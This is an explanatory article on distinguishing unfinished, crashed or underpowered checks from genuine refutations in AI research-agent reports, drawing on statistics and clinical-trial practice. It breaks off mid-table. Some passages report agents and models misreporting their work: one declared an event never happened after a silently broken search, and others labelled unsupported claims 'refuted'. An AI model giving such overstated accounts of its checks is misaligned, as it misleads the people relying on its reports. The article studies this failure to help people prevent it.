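# Telling Unfinished Checks from Negative Findings in the Reports of AI Research Agents

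## How can a research agent's check end?

A research agent is an AI system that plans and runs searches, code or experiments by itself and reports its conclusions. Most current ones pair a large language model, which decides what to do next, with software that carries out the decision. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an agent if it chooses the next action during at least one stage of research (finding ideas, reading the literature, running experiments or writing up). It excludes systems that a person steers at every step.

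A research agent usually ends its work with a report on which statements held up. Some of the checks behind the report may not have finished, and others may have been too weak to settle anything. The report can still label the statements "refuted" or "confirmed", and the reader cannot tell from the wording alone which checks were unfinished or inconclusive.

### Claims, checks and verifiers

Most questions people bring to an agent are too broad to test directly. Suppose a company wants to know why its image classifier, a program that sorts photographs into categories, became less accurate in March. The agent has to break that question into claims, statements that can be true or false. One claim might be that a new routine for resizing the photographs caused the drop, and another that the photographs added in March were mislabeled. For each claim, the agent plans a check, a procedure meant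 to produce evidence for or against it. To check the resizing claim, it could train the classifier five times with the old routine and five times with the new one, then compare the accuracies.

In many systems, a verifier checks the agent's claim and decides whether to accept it. The verifier may be a program, another model or a person, and some verifiers are much more reliable than others. Ding and colleagues put proof assistants such as Lean at the strong end. In these programs, a mathematician or a model writes a proof as code and the computer checks every step. Systems like FunSearch, where a language model proposes programs and an evaluator runs each one, are a little below that. At the weak end, a language model reads the work and gives an opinion. The developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, found that GPT-4 could not reliably separate correct outcomes from flawed ones when used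 this way.

When no program can check a result, people have to, and that takes time. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes an internal model's attempts at ten research-level mathematics problems and acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Until experts have read such a proof, nobody knows whether the agent's argument works.

### What stops a check

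The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, limits its budget and records its runs. Many interruptions happen because the harness is working as intended. It counts tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes, and ends the run when the count reaches a limit. It can cap hours or dollars in the same way.

A check can also end because the context window is full. The window is the amount of text the model can take into account at once, and a long run fills it with old search results and program output. Some harnesses then stop. Others delete or condense the earlier text and let the model continue, but this can remove the plan for a half-finished check. If that happens, the check never resumes and no error message appears.

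A check can also go unfinished because of problems outside the harness. A training job may run out of memory and crash, a website may block automated visitors, or a verifier may never return a result because its server is overloaded or the only specialist who could read the proof is busy. A website that blocks the agent would do so whether the claim was true or false, so the blocked page isn't evidence either way. But if a search tool returns an empty page instead of an error, the model receives the same input as when a search finds nothing relevant. Only the harness's log can show which happened, if it recorded the error.

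Outsiders usually can't see that log. Ding and colleagues examined the public record of 24 runnable research systems and found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces (step-by-step records) needed to reproduce a run. For most of these systems, a reader who doubts a finding can inspect the code but can't see whether a particular check finished.

### Two questions behind the word "failed"

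"The check failed" can mean that the training job crashed, or that the job ran without errors but the old resizing routine did not bring the accuracy back. Engineers often use "failed" both ways and usually know from context which one they mean, but a reader of an agent's report doesn't have that context.

A check's execution status describes whether it finished, and can be finished, interrupted, crashed, never started, or invalid, which means that a fault in the check makes its output worthless. A claim's verdict describes what the evidence shows about it, and can be supported, refuted, conflicting or undecided. A claim can have several checks behind it, so if one crashes, the others can still settle the claim.

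The two questions together give five endings that a report has to keep apart. The classifier shows all of them.

If the ten training runs finish, and accuracy returns to its February level every time with the old routine and never with the new one, the check has finished and supports the claim. It has not ruled out that wrong labels also lowered accuracy, but that is a separate claim with its own check.

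The agent may instead read the company's logs and find that accuracy fell nine days before anyone installed the new routine. A cause cannot come after its effect, so this is positive evidence against the claim, and the agent can fairly call the claim "refuted".

The evidence can also be mixed. The old routine might restore accuracy on outdoor photographs but lower it further on indoor ones. The check worked, and the verdict is "conflicting". The claim may well have been too broad, in which case the agent should split it in two. It should not report only the result it saw last.

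The fourth ending causes the most confusion because it looks much like the second. Suppose the agent trained the classifier only once with each routine and saw no difference. If two runs with identical settings often differ by three percentage points, and the drop in March was two points, the comparison could easily have missed a real effect. The claim is still undecided, even though both runs finished without crashing. Statisticians would say the check had low power, where power is the probability of detecting an effect of a stated size if it exists.

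Finally, the budget may run out after three of the ten runs. This check is unfinished, and the claim is again undecided. It needs a different fix from the weak check, though people may be tempted to group the two because both leave the claim undecided. More money will let the agent complete the interrupted check. The weak check needs a better design, because repeating it unchanged will most likely produce another result that decides nothing.

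A check can stop early and still be finished. Suppose an agent plans to search a thousand cases for a counterexample to a general rule. If case 40 breaks the rule, the agent can stop, because one counterexample is enough to refute it. If the agent's budget runs out after case 40 and it has found nothing, the check is unfinished, because 960 cases remain unexamined and the rule may still be true or false.

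### OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026

A large public example comes from mathematics, where the difference between "no proof" and "false" is unusually clear. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The company had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). According to OpenAI, most of the results came from one prompt to one agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026), and the average result took roughly as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro (OpenAI, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*).

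The figure of 4,000 matters as much as the 372. When OpenAI published ten proofs in the summer, at a stated cost of less than $2,000 each, Willison (2026) noted in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the company had not said how many other problems had cost as much without being solved. OpenAI gave the total in October, and subtracting the 372 leaves about 3,600 problems on which it published nothing.

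Those 3,600 problems are as open as they were before the model tried them. Failed attempts at a proof, however many there are, do not show that a statement is false. That takes a proof of the opposite or a counterexample, and the model produced some of these too. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results. One refutation in Fortnow's catalogue, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), concerns Borsuk's conjecture in nine dimensions, which says that any bounded shape can be cut into ten pieces, each of smaller diameter than the whole. A single shape that cannot be cut this way disproves the conjecture.

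The total alone also doesn't show how the unsuccessful attempts ended. Some may have run out of budget, and others may have produced a complete argument that failed when someone checked it. What is known about effort suggests caution in drawing conclusions from any of them, because a larger attempt may well solve a problem that an ordinary one did not. One of the strongest results in the release is a proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. OpenAI noted that this result did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it used far more than three hours of computing. The company's earlier solution of the Navier–Stokes problem took 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars, according to the Scientific American article excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds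 More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

Among the 372, too, "solved" covers several situations. By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI described 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Solving a special case supports a narrower claim and leaves the general one undecided. Similarly, a manuscript in Fortnow's list refutes the claim that five colours are enough to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians have long known that seven are enough, but this proof doesn't settle whether six are.

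A proof also needs its own check. About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, which settles whether the argument proves the statement as typed. A person still has to compare the typed statement with the original problem. This is easy for the zeta result, since Leech and colleagues report that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition from Lean's mathematics library. For the results without a Lean proof, Fortnow quotes a warning in the repository's notes that the manuscripts are at different stages of verification and that some "could have issues". In such a case, the model has finished its check, the search for a proof, but the verifier has not finished checking that proof. A status of "finished" for the search therefore doesn't show whether the proof has been verified.

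In mathematics, evidence should not stay mixed. If one manuscript proves a statement and another disproves it, at least one contains a mistake, and the job is to find it. In experimental work, two conflicting results can both be sound.

An example of an invalid check emerged within a day of the release. On October 7, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch, the error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction the other two relied on. The withdrawal removed the support for the three results but did not show that any of them was false, so their verdict went from "supported" back to "undecided".

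Mixing up the endings does harm in either direction. If a report records an interrupted or weak check as a refutation, people drop an idea that may be true, and the mistake can last for years because nobody returns to a closed question. According to OpenAI, the ten problems in its summer release had seen no progress on their main result for at least a decade. Anyone who had taken that lack of progress for a negative answer would have had no reason to try again. If a report records an unfinished check as a confirmation, people build on it, and a later correction brings down their work along with the original claim. The sign error brought down two dependent papers this way. Other chains of dependent results in the release were more consequential. For example, the 62-page solution of Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers, which asks whether any algorithm can tell which equations have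 solutions in fractions, rested on two other new results that nobody had yet confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote on October 10.

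## When does finding nothing count against a claim?

A failed attempt at a proof leaves a mathematical statement open. An experiment that finds no effect can be evidence against the effect, but only if it was likely to detect the effect if there was one. A large, careful experiment and one too small to detect the effect can both end with "we found no significant difference", and readers tend to interpret both results the same way.

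Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it shows no statistically significant difference between treatments. Researchers who test for significance start from a null hypothesis, usually that the treatment makes no difference. They then calculate the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce data at least as far from "no difference" as theirs. If the p-value is below 5%, they call the result significant and reject the null hypothesis. If it is higher, they have failed to reject the null hypothesis, but they haven't shown that it is true. As Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, the calculation assumes the null hypothesis is true, so it can't measure how likely that hypothesis is.

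One of Altman and Bland's examples is a trial in patients with bleeding varices that compared the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy, an injection that seals the vein. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but recruited 100, which gave them only a 5% chance of a significant result even if a worthwhile difference existed. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were compatible with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

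Mistaking a non-significant result for evidence of no effect can lead to avoidable deaths. Streptokinase dissolves blood clots, and 24 trials tested it or similar drugs after heart attacks. Only five found a statistically significant effect. Taken together, the trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths, but according to Altman and Bland, the non-significant results long delayed recognition of the drug's value. The misreading is still common. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* estimates that about 81% of psychology articles that discussed a non-significant effect in 2009, 2015 and 2021 may have treated it as no effect.

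### Reading the interval

A confidence interval is more informative than the word "significant". The procedure for computing a 95% confidence interval captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. In practice, readers can treat the interval as the range of effects that the data don't rule out. To use it, they also need a smallest effect of interest, which is the smallest effect that would change what anyone does.

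A result is negative if the interval contains only effects too small to matter, and inconclusive if it contains both zero and effects large enough to matter. In *Negative and neutral results matter in abdominal wall surgery*, López-Cano and Garcia-Alamino (2026) note that a non-significant estimate with a narrow interval may exclude any benefit large enough to justify a new operation that costs more than the old one.

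The image classifier lost two percentage points of accuracy in March. Suppose the company cares about any cause that accounts for at least one of those points, and accuracy varies between identical training runs with a standard deviation of two points. The agent trains the classifier five times with each resizing routine, and the old routine averages 0.3 points higher. The 95% interval for this difference runs from −2.6 to +3.2 points. The new routine could explain the whole drop or none of it, so the claim is undecided.

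Now suppose the agent does fifty runs with each routine and finds a difference of 0.1 points. The interval shrinks to between −0.7 and +0.9. The agent can report that the new routine did not lower accuracy by a full point. It still can't report that the routine had no effect, because a loss of half a point is within the interval.

### How far a null result should lower confidence

Many trial planners aim for 80% power. *Strengthening causal inference from randomised controlled trials of complex interventions* (Leroy, Frongillo and colleagues, 2022) points out that this means missing a real effect one time in five. Many studies have less power. *Interpreting Null Findings from Trials of Alcohol Brief Interventions* (Heather, 2014) describes a simulation of 1,500 experiments with 32 people in each group and a real, medium-sized effect. The power was 52%, and 48.4% of the experiments gave a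 null result.

Suppose an agent tests 200 claims, half of them true, with checks that have 20% power and a 5% false-positive rate. It misses 80 of the 100 true claims and correctly gets null results for 95 of the 100 false ones. So 80 of its 175 null results, or 46%, belong to true claims. Since 50% of the claims were true to begin with, a null result is almost no evidence against a claim. With 80% power, 20 of 115 null results, or 17%, would belong to true claims. With 95% power, 5 of 100 would.

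In general, if p is the probability of the claim before the check and α is the false-positive rate, its probability after a null result is

p(1 − power) / [p(1 − power) + (1 − p)(1 − α)]

The starting probability makes a large difference, as these results for a 5% false-positive rate show:

| Power | Claim 10% likely beforehand | 50% likely | 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
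| 20% | 9% | 46% | 88% |
| 80% | 2% | 17% | 65% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 5% | 32% |

The octreotide trial belongs in the top row. Its power was no higher than the false-positive rate, so its null result should not have changed anyone's mind. Even with the usual 80% power, a null result leaves a claim that was 90% likely still 65% likely. An agent that called such claims "refuted" would be wrong about two-thirds of the time.

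The formula needs the power to detect the claimed effect, and planners often overestimate effects. Van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues (2023) estimated in *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials* that the great majority of the 23,551 trials they examined had much lower power for the actual effects than the 80 or 90% they had for the planned ones. If the claim is only that a treatment helps somewhat, a null result from such a trial is weaker evidence against it than the planned power suggests. The formula also assumes that the check worked, but a bug in an agent's code can produce a null result no matter how many runs the agent does.

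### Two ways to earn a negative verdict

In equivalence testing, the researcher reverses the ordinary test by assuming that the effect is large enough to matter and trying to reject that assumption. Halsey illustrates this with invented data on the heart rates of red deer when walking and when rutting. The researcher decides in advance that a difference of less than 10 beats a minute isn't meaningful. One test then checks whether the difference is below +10 (p = 0.003), and another whether it is above −10 (p = 0.01). Both p-values are below 0.05, so the researcher can conclude that any difference is too small to matter. This procedure, called "two one-sided tests", gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −10 and +10.

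In a second version of the example, the two p-values are 0.003 and 0.437. The data no longer exclude a difference of 10 beats or more in one direction, so the result is inconclusive. An ordinary significance test gives p = 0.245 in both versions, so that figure alone can't distinguish them.

The usual objection to equivalence testing is that the result depends on the margin. In the classifier example with fifty runs per routine, the larger of the two p-values is about 0.01 if the margin is one percentage point and 0.16 if it is half a point. Anyone who sets the margin after seeing the data can therefore choose the result. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) recommends that people who know the subject set the margin before the study and also report how the answer changes with other margins. A second drawback is that showing an effect is absent usually takes a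 larger sample than showing it is present.

The other approach uses a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data if there is no effect divided by their probability if there is one. A factor of 5 means that the data are five times as probable without an effect. Multiplying the odds against an effect before the study by the factor gives the odds against it afterwards, so a factor of 5 lowers a claim's probability from 50% to 17%. By convention, a factor of 3 is moderate or "substantial" evidence and 10 is strong. A factor near 1 means that the data don't favour either side.

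To calculate it, the researcher has to state which effects would be plausible if there were one. This is the prior distribution. Suppose it is a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation s, and the study gives an estimate d with standard error e. Pawel and colleagues' formula then becomes

Bayes factor = √(1 + s²/e²) × exp{−½[d²/e² − d²/(e² + s²)]}

With s set at two points, the size of the drop in March, the factor is 1.8 for the five-run comparison and 4.9 for the fifty-run comparison. As with the intervals, only the fifty-run comparison counts for much against the claim.

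But on the same data, the fifty-run factor is 2.6 if s is one point and 9.7 if s is four, which moves the verdict from inconclusive to almost strong evidence for no effect. A wide prior puts much of its weight on large effects, which the data contradict, so "no effect" looks better by comparison. An agent could therefore dismiss a claim just by saying it expected a huge effect. As with the margin, the remedy is to choose the prior beforehand and also report the results for other priors.

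The two methods also test different claims. A claim that a change makes no difference at all calls for the Bayes factor, while equivalence testing suits the more common claim that any difference is too small to matter. Pawel and colleagues reanalysed a cancer-biology experiment with 514 observations and a replication with 1,153. The samples were so large that the Bayes factors were evidence against an effect of exactly zero, even though the equivalence tests showed that the effect was within the margin.

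Either method is much stricter than checking for non-significance. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which repeated published laboratory experiments, tried to replicate 15 null results. It counted a replication as a success if both the original and the repeat were non-significant, and 11 of the 15 passed. When Pawel and colleagues applied equivalence tests with a generous margin, only four passed. Only one had a Bayes factor above 3 in both studies. They also note that under the project's rule, a team could almost always succeed by making its samples small enough. A research agent with a small budget could succeed in the same way, because a small check will usually find no significant effect.

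### What reanalyses of negative trials found

Efthimiou, Chalkou and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian probabilistic statements for communicating clinical trial results*, re-examined 130 trials from 2021 in leading medical journals that had reported non-significant primary outcomes. For 113 of the outcomes, the trials gave the effect as a ratio, such as the risk of death with the treatment divided by the risk without it. In 23 of these, the probability that the treatment was better than the control still exceeded 90%. With a prior that treated large effects as unlikely, the number was 20.

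One of the trials tested the drug blinatumomab against chemotherapy in children and young adults whose leukaemia had returned. The estimated rate of relapse or death was 30% lower with the drug, but the confidence interval ran from 53% lower to 3% higher, so the difference was not statistically significant. Efthimiou and colleagues put the probability that the drug was better at 96%, and the probability that it cut the rate by at least a fifth at 74%, so it would be wrong to call the benefit "refuted".

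Some of the 23 are probably flukes. The main analysis used priors that assume almost no earlier knowledge, which the paper does not recommend for practice. With such priors, chance would have put about nine of the 113 non-significant outcomes above 90% even if every treatment had been useless. The actual number, 23, is well over twice that.

Perneger and Gayet-Ageron (2023), in *Evidence of Lack of Treatment Efficacy Derived From Statistically Nonsignificant Results*, had studied the same 130 trials and reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. They compared "no effect" with the effect each trial's planners assumed when choosing the sample size. Of 169 null results, 154 fitted "no effect" better, and 52% did so by more than 100 to 1.

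The findings are compatible because Efthimiou and colleagues counted any benefit, however small. A treatment that works a little can have a high probability of being better than the control even when the data almost rule out the benefit its developers hoped for. So an agent that reports a null result has to state how large an effect it has ruled out. Perneger and Gayet-Ageron's measure also depends on how large a benefit the planners planned for. Two trials with similar results got ratios of about 1 and 9.6 in favour of "no effect", mainly because one team had planned for a bigger benefit.

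Both analyses favour the treatment in a trial of surgery before birth for babies with a hole in the diaphragm. Survival was 27% higher with surgery, close to the 36% the trial's planners had assumed. The data favoured the planned effect over no effect by five to one, and the probability of some survival benefit was 97%, but the trial's report said that it "did not show a significant benefit".

Null results in fertility medicine look more informative. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* (Gao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) computed Bayes factors for 35 trials from four leading journals. In 22 trials, the data favoured no effect by more than 3 to 1. The Bayes factors were inconclusive for another four trials that had been non-significant or had only shown that a treatment was not inferior. Trials in this field have grown, which may help.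 Five of every six from 2021 to 2025 had at least 700 participants.

Even so, 3 to 1 is weak evidence for calling a claim "refuted". If the treatment had an even chance of working beforehand, a factor of 3 lowers that chance to 25%, and the strongest null result among the 35, at about 10 to 1, lowers it to 9%. Gao and colleagues also report that changing the width of a bell-shaped prior from 0.5 to 2 changed no trial's classification. That is hard to reconcile with the formula above, which gives a rise in the factor from about 3.5 to 13 for a trial with a standard error of 0.15 and no observed difference. The count of 22 is better treated as approximate.

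### When a search comes back empty

Agents spend much of their time searching through papers, code and messages, and the same reasoning applies there. Let p be the probability that an item exists, and r the probability that the search would find it if it did. After a fruitless search, the probability that the item exists is

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + 1 − p]

This is the earlier formula with the false-positive rate set to zero, since anyone can open a found item and see whether it is the right one. If the item has a 50% chance of existing before the search, finding nothing with r = 60% lowers that to 29%, and finding nothing with r = 95% lowers it to about 5%. A second empty search with r = 60% lowers the 29% to 14%, but only if it misses things for different reasons than the first. If both searches use a term that the missing paper doesn't use, the second adds no evidence.

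r can also be zero without anyone noticing. The essay *"Not found" is not "does not exist"* (2026) describes an agent asked to verify an event. The agent searched a chat workspace, got no results, and reported that the event had never happened, although it had. One query contained a person's display name where the software expected an ID, and the software returned an empty list instead of an error. Another query produced so much output that it went into a separate file, which the agent never opened. The agent had run a test query to check that the search tool worked, but the test left out the faulty part.

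The essay recommends a positive control, which means using the same filters to search for something known to be there. If the known item doesn't appear, the empty result doesn't count against the claim. If it does appear, the filters work, though the collection may still be incomplete. When the agent completely searches a known collection, r is effectively 1, so it can safely say that a certain channel contains no matching message from a certain week, but it can't say the same of other channels.

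Careful wording helps readers interpret a report of finding nothing. *Glycyrrhizic Acid Class Compounds in Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor Therapy* (2026), a review of liquorice compounds in cancer treatment, distinguishes "not identified by our search" from "not reported" in a particular study and from "not yet tested". It also dates its search, so a reader can disprove a "not identified" statement by finding one earlier paper.

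*Missing data as data* gives a rule that is useful in searches for counterexamples. If an event doesn't occur in n observations, a 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from 0 to 3/n. If an agent checks 40 randomly chosen cases out of a thousand and finds no exception to a rule, up to 7.5% of cases could still be exceptions. The agent has shown that exceptions aren't very common, but whether there are any remains undecided.

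Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, use a more permissive standard. They tested how well AI systems can search the literature to judge 718 scientific claims from databases maintained by experts. A system can answer "support", "refute" or "uncertain". It should answer "refute" if the literature contradicts the claim or if a thorough search finds nothing to substantiate it. They explain that a claim carries the burden of proof, and that the label concerns whether the evidence warrants accepting the claim and is "not a metaphysical assertion that the claim is false".

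This rule is sensible for someone who maintains a database, because an entry that nobody can support should probably be removed. But a reader who sees "refuted" in an agent's report will assume that someone has evidence against the claim. Ai and colleagues compare their rule to significance testing, but that comparison counts against the rule, since failing to reject a null hypothesis doesn't establish it. They also reserve "uncertain" for claims with relevant but unclear evidence, so a claim that nobody has studied would be labeled "refute".

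In one of their experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 406 claims about molecular biology, using a single expert-selected abstract for each, and its verdicts matched the databases 60.3% of the time. When it was instead given five abstracts from a simple search, agreement fell to 52.2%. Both methods produced too many "refute" verdicts because the model treated a lack of support as refutation.

FIRE, a fact-checking system, judged 85 claims from nuclear physics, each stating that a certain nucleus has a long-lived excited state. According to the database, 77 of the claims are true and eight are false. FIRE agreed with the database on 8% and answered "uncertain" on 12%, so it was wrong about roughly 68 claims. At most eight of those errors could involve false claims, so FIRE must have labelled at least 60 real states "refute". The formula makes this error less surprising. When 91% of claims are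 true and a search finds existing support half the time, a claim still has an 83% chance of being true after the search finds nothing. If the search finds existing support nine times in ten, the chance is still 49%.

Claude Code and Codex, general-purpose agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, were more cautious on the same claims. Claude Code answered "uncertain" on 65% of them and gave wrong verdicts on 13%, while Codex answered "uncertain" on 59% and gave wrong verdicts on 22%. Random guessing would get 32% wrong. But the main score counts "uncertain" as a miss, so both agents ranked below random guessing.

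## What did clinical trials learn from patients who drop out?

The calculations for null results assume complete data. Clinical trials rarely have it, because patients move away, feel too ill to travel or stop answering the phone. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of four leading medical journals in which the median trial lacked the main outcome for about 9% of its patients. In another review, the figure for palliative care was 23%. How researchers should treat these patients depends on why they left and what the trial was meant to find out.

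### Why leaving out the dropouts biases a comparison

Random assignment makes the groups in a trial alike at first, apart from chance differences. Some patients drop out later, and the treatment can affect which ones do.

Suppose a drug for back pain does nothing except cause nausea. Researchers assign 100 patients to the drug and 100 to a placebo. Each group has 50 patients with mild pain, of whom 40 recover within 12 weeks, and 50 with severe pain, of whom 10 recover. The recovery rate is 50% in both groups. But nausea causes 25 of the severe patients to drop out of the drug group, including 5 who later recover. Of the 75 who stay, 45 recover, or 60%. If the researchers leave out the dropouts, the drug appears to beat the placebo by ten percentage points.

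Equal dropout in the two groups doesn't always prevent bias. Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Missing Data and Intention-to-Treat Analyses*, consider a trial in which sicker patients leave both groups at the same rate. The remaining patients still give a fair comparison, but only for healthier people. If the drug works differently in sicker people, the result is wrong for the population the trial set out to study.

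### Intention-to-treat and per-protocol analyses

In an intention-to-treat analysis, researchers include every patient and count each one in the group they were randomly assigned to. A patient who throws the drug away still counts in the drug group. This keeps the groups as alike as randomisation made them. It estimates the effect of being assigned to a treatment. According to Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026), in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, the analysis needs essentially no assumptions as long as no outcomes are missing.

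Intention-to-treat results measure the effect of being assigned a drug, which can be smaller than the effect of taking it. If a drug raises the recovery rate by 20 points among people who take it, and a random half of the drug group never starts, the trial will show about 10 points. Critics often call this a bias towards "no effect", but Hernán and colleagues reply that it isn't bias, because 10 points is the correct effect of assignment. The dilution still matters for null results, since researchers need about four times as many patients to detect an effect half as large. A null result from a trial in which many patients stopped the drug is therefore weak evidence that the drug does nothing for those who take it.

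The per-protocol effect is the difference the trial would have shown if everyone had followed the protocol, the trial's written plan. People often confuse it with the effect among the patients who did follow the protocol. The usual "per-protocol analysis" drops everyone else, which is the mistake in the nausea example. A better method gives extra weight to the remaining patients who resemble the ones who left. Half of the severe patients in the drug group left, so each of the 25 who stayed counts twice. Their 5 recoveries become 10 out of 50, and the drug group's recovery rate returns to 50%. This works only if the researchers measured severity and no unmeasured factor affected both leaving and recovery. The trial's data can't confirm that second condition.

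The protocol also has to define what counts as following it. Hernán and colleagues compare a man who stops a drug because he dislikes his doctor with a woman who stops because of serious side effects. If the protocol tells patients to stop when they have serious side effects, only the man deviated from it.

The names of these analyses do not reliably describe what researchers did. One trial quoted by Hopewell and colleagues used a "modified intention-to-treat approach" that left out everyone without a measurement at week 36. They advise researchers to avoid such labels and state which patients each analysis includes.

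### Three kinds of missing data

Statisticians sort missing values into three kinds, following a scheme that goes back to Donald Rubin's work in the 1970s.

Values are missing completely at random if their absence has nothing to do with the patients. For example, a freezer breaks down and ruins one day's blood samples. The trial loses precision, but the remaining samples still represent all the patients.

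The term "missing at random" is misleading, because it covers values that are missing in a pattern, provided the recorded data explain that pattern. Suppose older patients skip the final visit more often because the clinic is far away. If those who skip it do as well, on average, as patients of the same age who attend, the researchers can use age to correct for the missing results.

Values are "missing not at random" if their absence depends on the values themselves, even after accounting for everything the researchers recorded. This can happen when patients stay home because their pain has returned, or because they feel cured and see no reason to come back.

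Researchers usually can't tell from their data whether values are missing at random or not at random, because they would need the missing values to check. They can phone patients who dropped out to look for clues, but every correction for missing outcomes depends partly on an assumption.

### Deciding what the trial should estimate

Some arguments about dropouts are really about what question the trial should answer. In its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), also known as E9(R1), the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) asks researchers to settle that question before they design the trial. ICH writes common guidelines for drug companies and regulators, and the American, European and Chinese regulators have all adopted this one.

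The central term is the estimand, the exact quantity that the trial should estimate. It has four attributes: the treatments, the population, the variable measured in each patient, and the summary that compares the groups. For the back-pain drug, the trial could compare the drug with a placebo in adults who have had pain for at least three months, record whether each patient recovers by week 12, and summarize the result as the difference between the two recovery rates.

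The researchers also have to decide how to treat intercurrent events. These are events after treatment starts that change what the outcome means or whether it exists, such as stopping the drug, taking another painkiller or dying. Some statisticians count this decision as a fifth attribute. *Incorporating estimands into meta-analyses of clinical trials* (Remiro-Azócar, Polavieja and colleagues, 2025) does so, but Hernán and colleagues think ICH intended only four. ICH describes five strategies for handling these events. The table applies them to a patient who stops the back-pain drug in week 4 because of nausea.

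| Strategy | Question | What happens to this patient's result |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | How do people do after being assigned the drug, whether or not they keep taking it? | Her condition in week 12 counts as it is |
| Hypothetical | How would people do if the event did not happen? | Researchers estimate how she would have done on the drug |
| Composite variable | How many people recover without the event? | She counts as not recovered |
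| While on treatment | How do people do until the event? | Only her pain up to week 4 counts |
| Principal stratum | What is the effect among people who could tolerate the drug? | She is outside the population |

The strategies can give different answers from the same patients, and each answer can be correct. A doctor choosing what to prescribe may want the treatment-policy answer, because patients outside trials also stop taking drugs. A patient who already knows she tolerates the drug may care more about the principal-stratum answer.

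Not every strategy suits every event. The treatment policy strategy doesn't work for death, because a dead patient has no pain score in week 12. ICH is also sceptical of hypothetical questions about how patients would have done if they had continued despite a harmful reaction, since being unable to tolerate a drug can itself be a bad outcome.

Hernán and colleagues object that "while on treatment" specifies how to handle data but doesn't define the question. They also see little practical use for principal strata, because nobody can identify who belongs to them. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to know which placebo patients would have tolerated the drug, but those patients never took it. This second objection seems less damaging if doctors can find out who tolerates a drug by trying it for a week. ICH mentions a trial period before randomisation as one way to find such patients.

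The choice can matter a lot in cancer trials, where researchers sometimes let control patients switch to the new drug when their disease gets worse. A treatment-policy analysis then compares the new drug with "the old treatment, followed by the new drug". Remiro-Azócar and colleagues point out that this comparison does little to help a health service decide whether to pay for the drug, because its current patients can't switch to it. The hypothetical question fits that decision better, but answering it requires assumptions that nobody can verify. Germany's assessment institute opposes this approach for that reason, while its counterpart in England and Wales accepts that it may be useful.

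### Stopping treatment is different from leaving the study

A patient who stops taking the drug may still come to the clinic in week 12, so her outcome is available. ICH classes her stopping as an intercurrent event. If a patient takes every pill and then moves abroad, nobody records the outcome, and ICH classes this as a missing-data problem.

Missing data differs from an intercurrent event because it doesn't change the outcome. The patient who moved abroad either has back pain in week 12 or doesn't, and this means the same as it would if she had stayed, but the researchers don't know which is true. They also choose the estimand, the effect they want to know, before the trial begins, so it can't depend on which patients they later fail to reach. Death, by contrast, leaves no outcome to collect, so ICH does not generally treat measurements after death as missing.

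Whether a value counts as missing also depends on the estimand. If a patient stops treatment in week 4 and nobody records their pain in week 12, the week-12 value is missing for a treatment-policy analysis, but not for an analysis of pain while on treatment, which only uses values from before the patient stopped.

A patient may give up on a drug that isn't working and then leave the study. If the researchers record only "lost to follow-up", they hide the more informative event, which is that the patient stopped treatment. ICH therefore recommends planning in advance to collect the reasons. Researchers should also keep measuring patients who stop treatment if the estimand needs those results. According to Remiro-Azócar and colleagues, many past analyses reported as intention-to-treat came from trials that had stopped following patients after an event like stopping treatment.

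### Filling in the missing outcomes

Even a careful trial will be missing some outcomes. Suppose another back-pain trial assigns 100 patients to a drug and 100 to a placebo. In week 12, the researchers reach 80 patients in the drug group, of whom 48 have recovered, and 90 in the placebo group, of whom 45 have recovered. The recovery rates among these completers are 60% and 50%, the same as in the nausea example, where the drug was useless.

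With 100 patients in each group, every recovery is worth one percentage point. If a of the 20 missing drug patients recovered, and b of the 10 missing placebo patients, the difference between the groups is

(48 + a) − (45 + b) = 3 + a − b

Each method for handling missing outcomes amounts to a choice of a and b.

| Method | a (of 20) | b (of 10) | Drug minus placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completers only | 12 | 5 | +10 |
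| Missing counted as failures | 0 | 0 | +3 |
| Last value carried forward | 4 | 1 | +6 |
| Multiple imputation using severity | 6 | 2 | +7 |
| Worst case for the drug | 0 | 10 | −7 |
| Best case for the drug | 20 | 0 | +23 |

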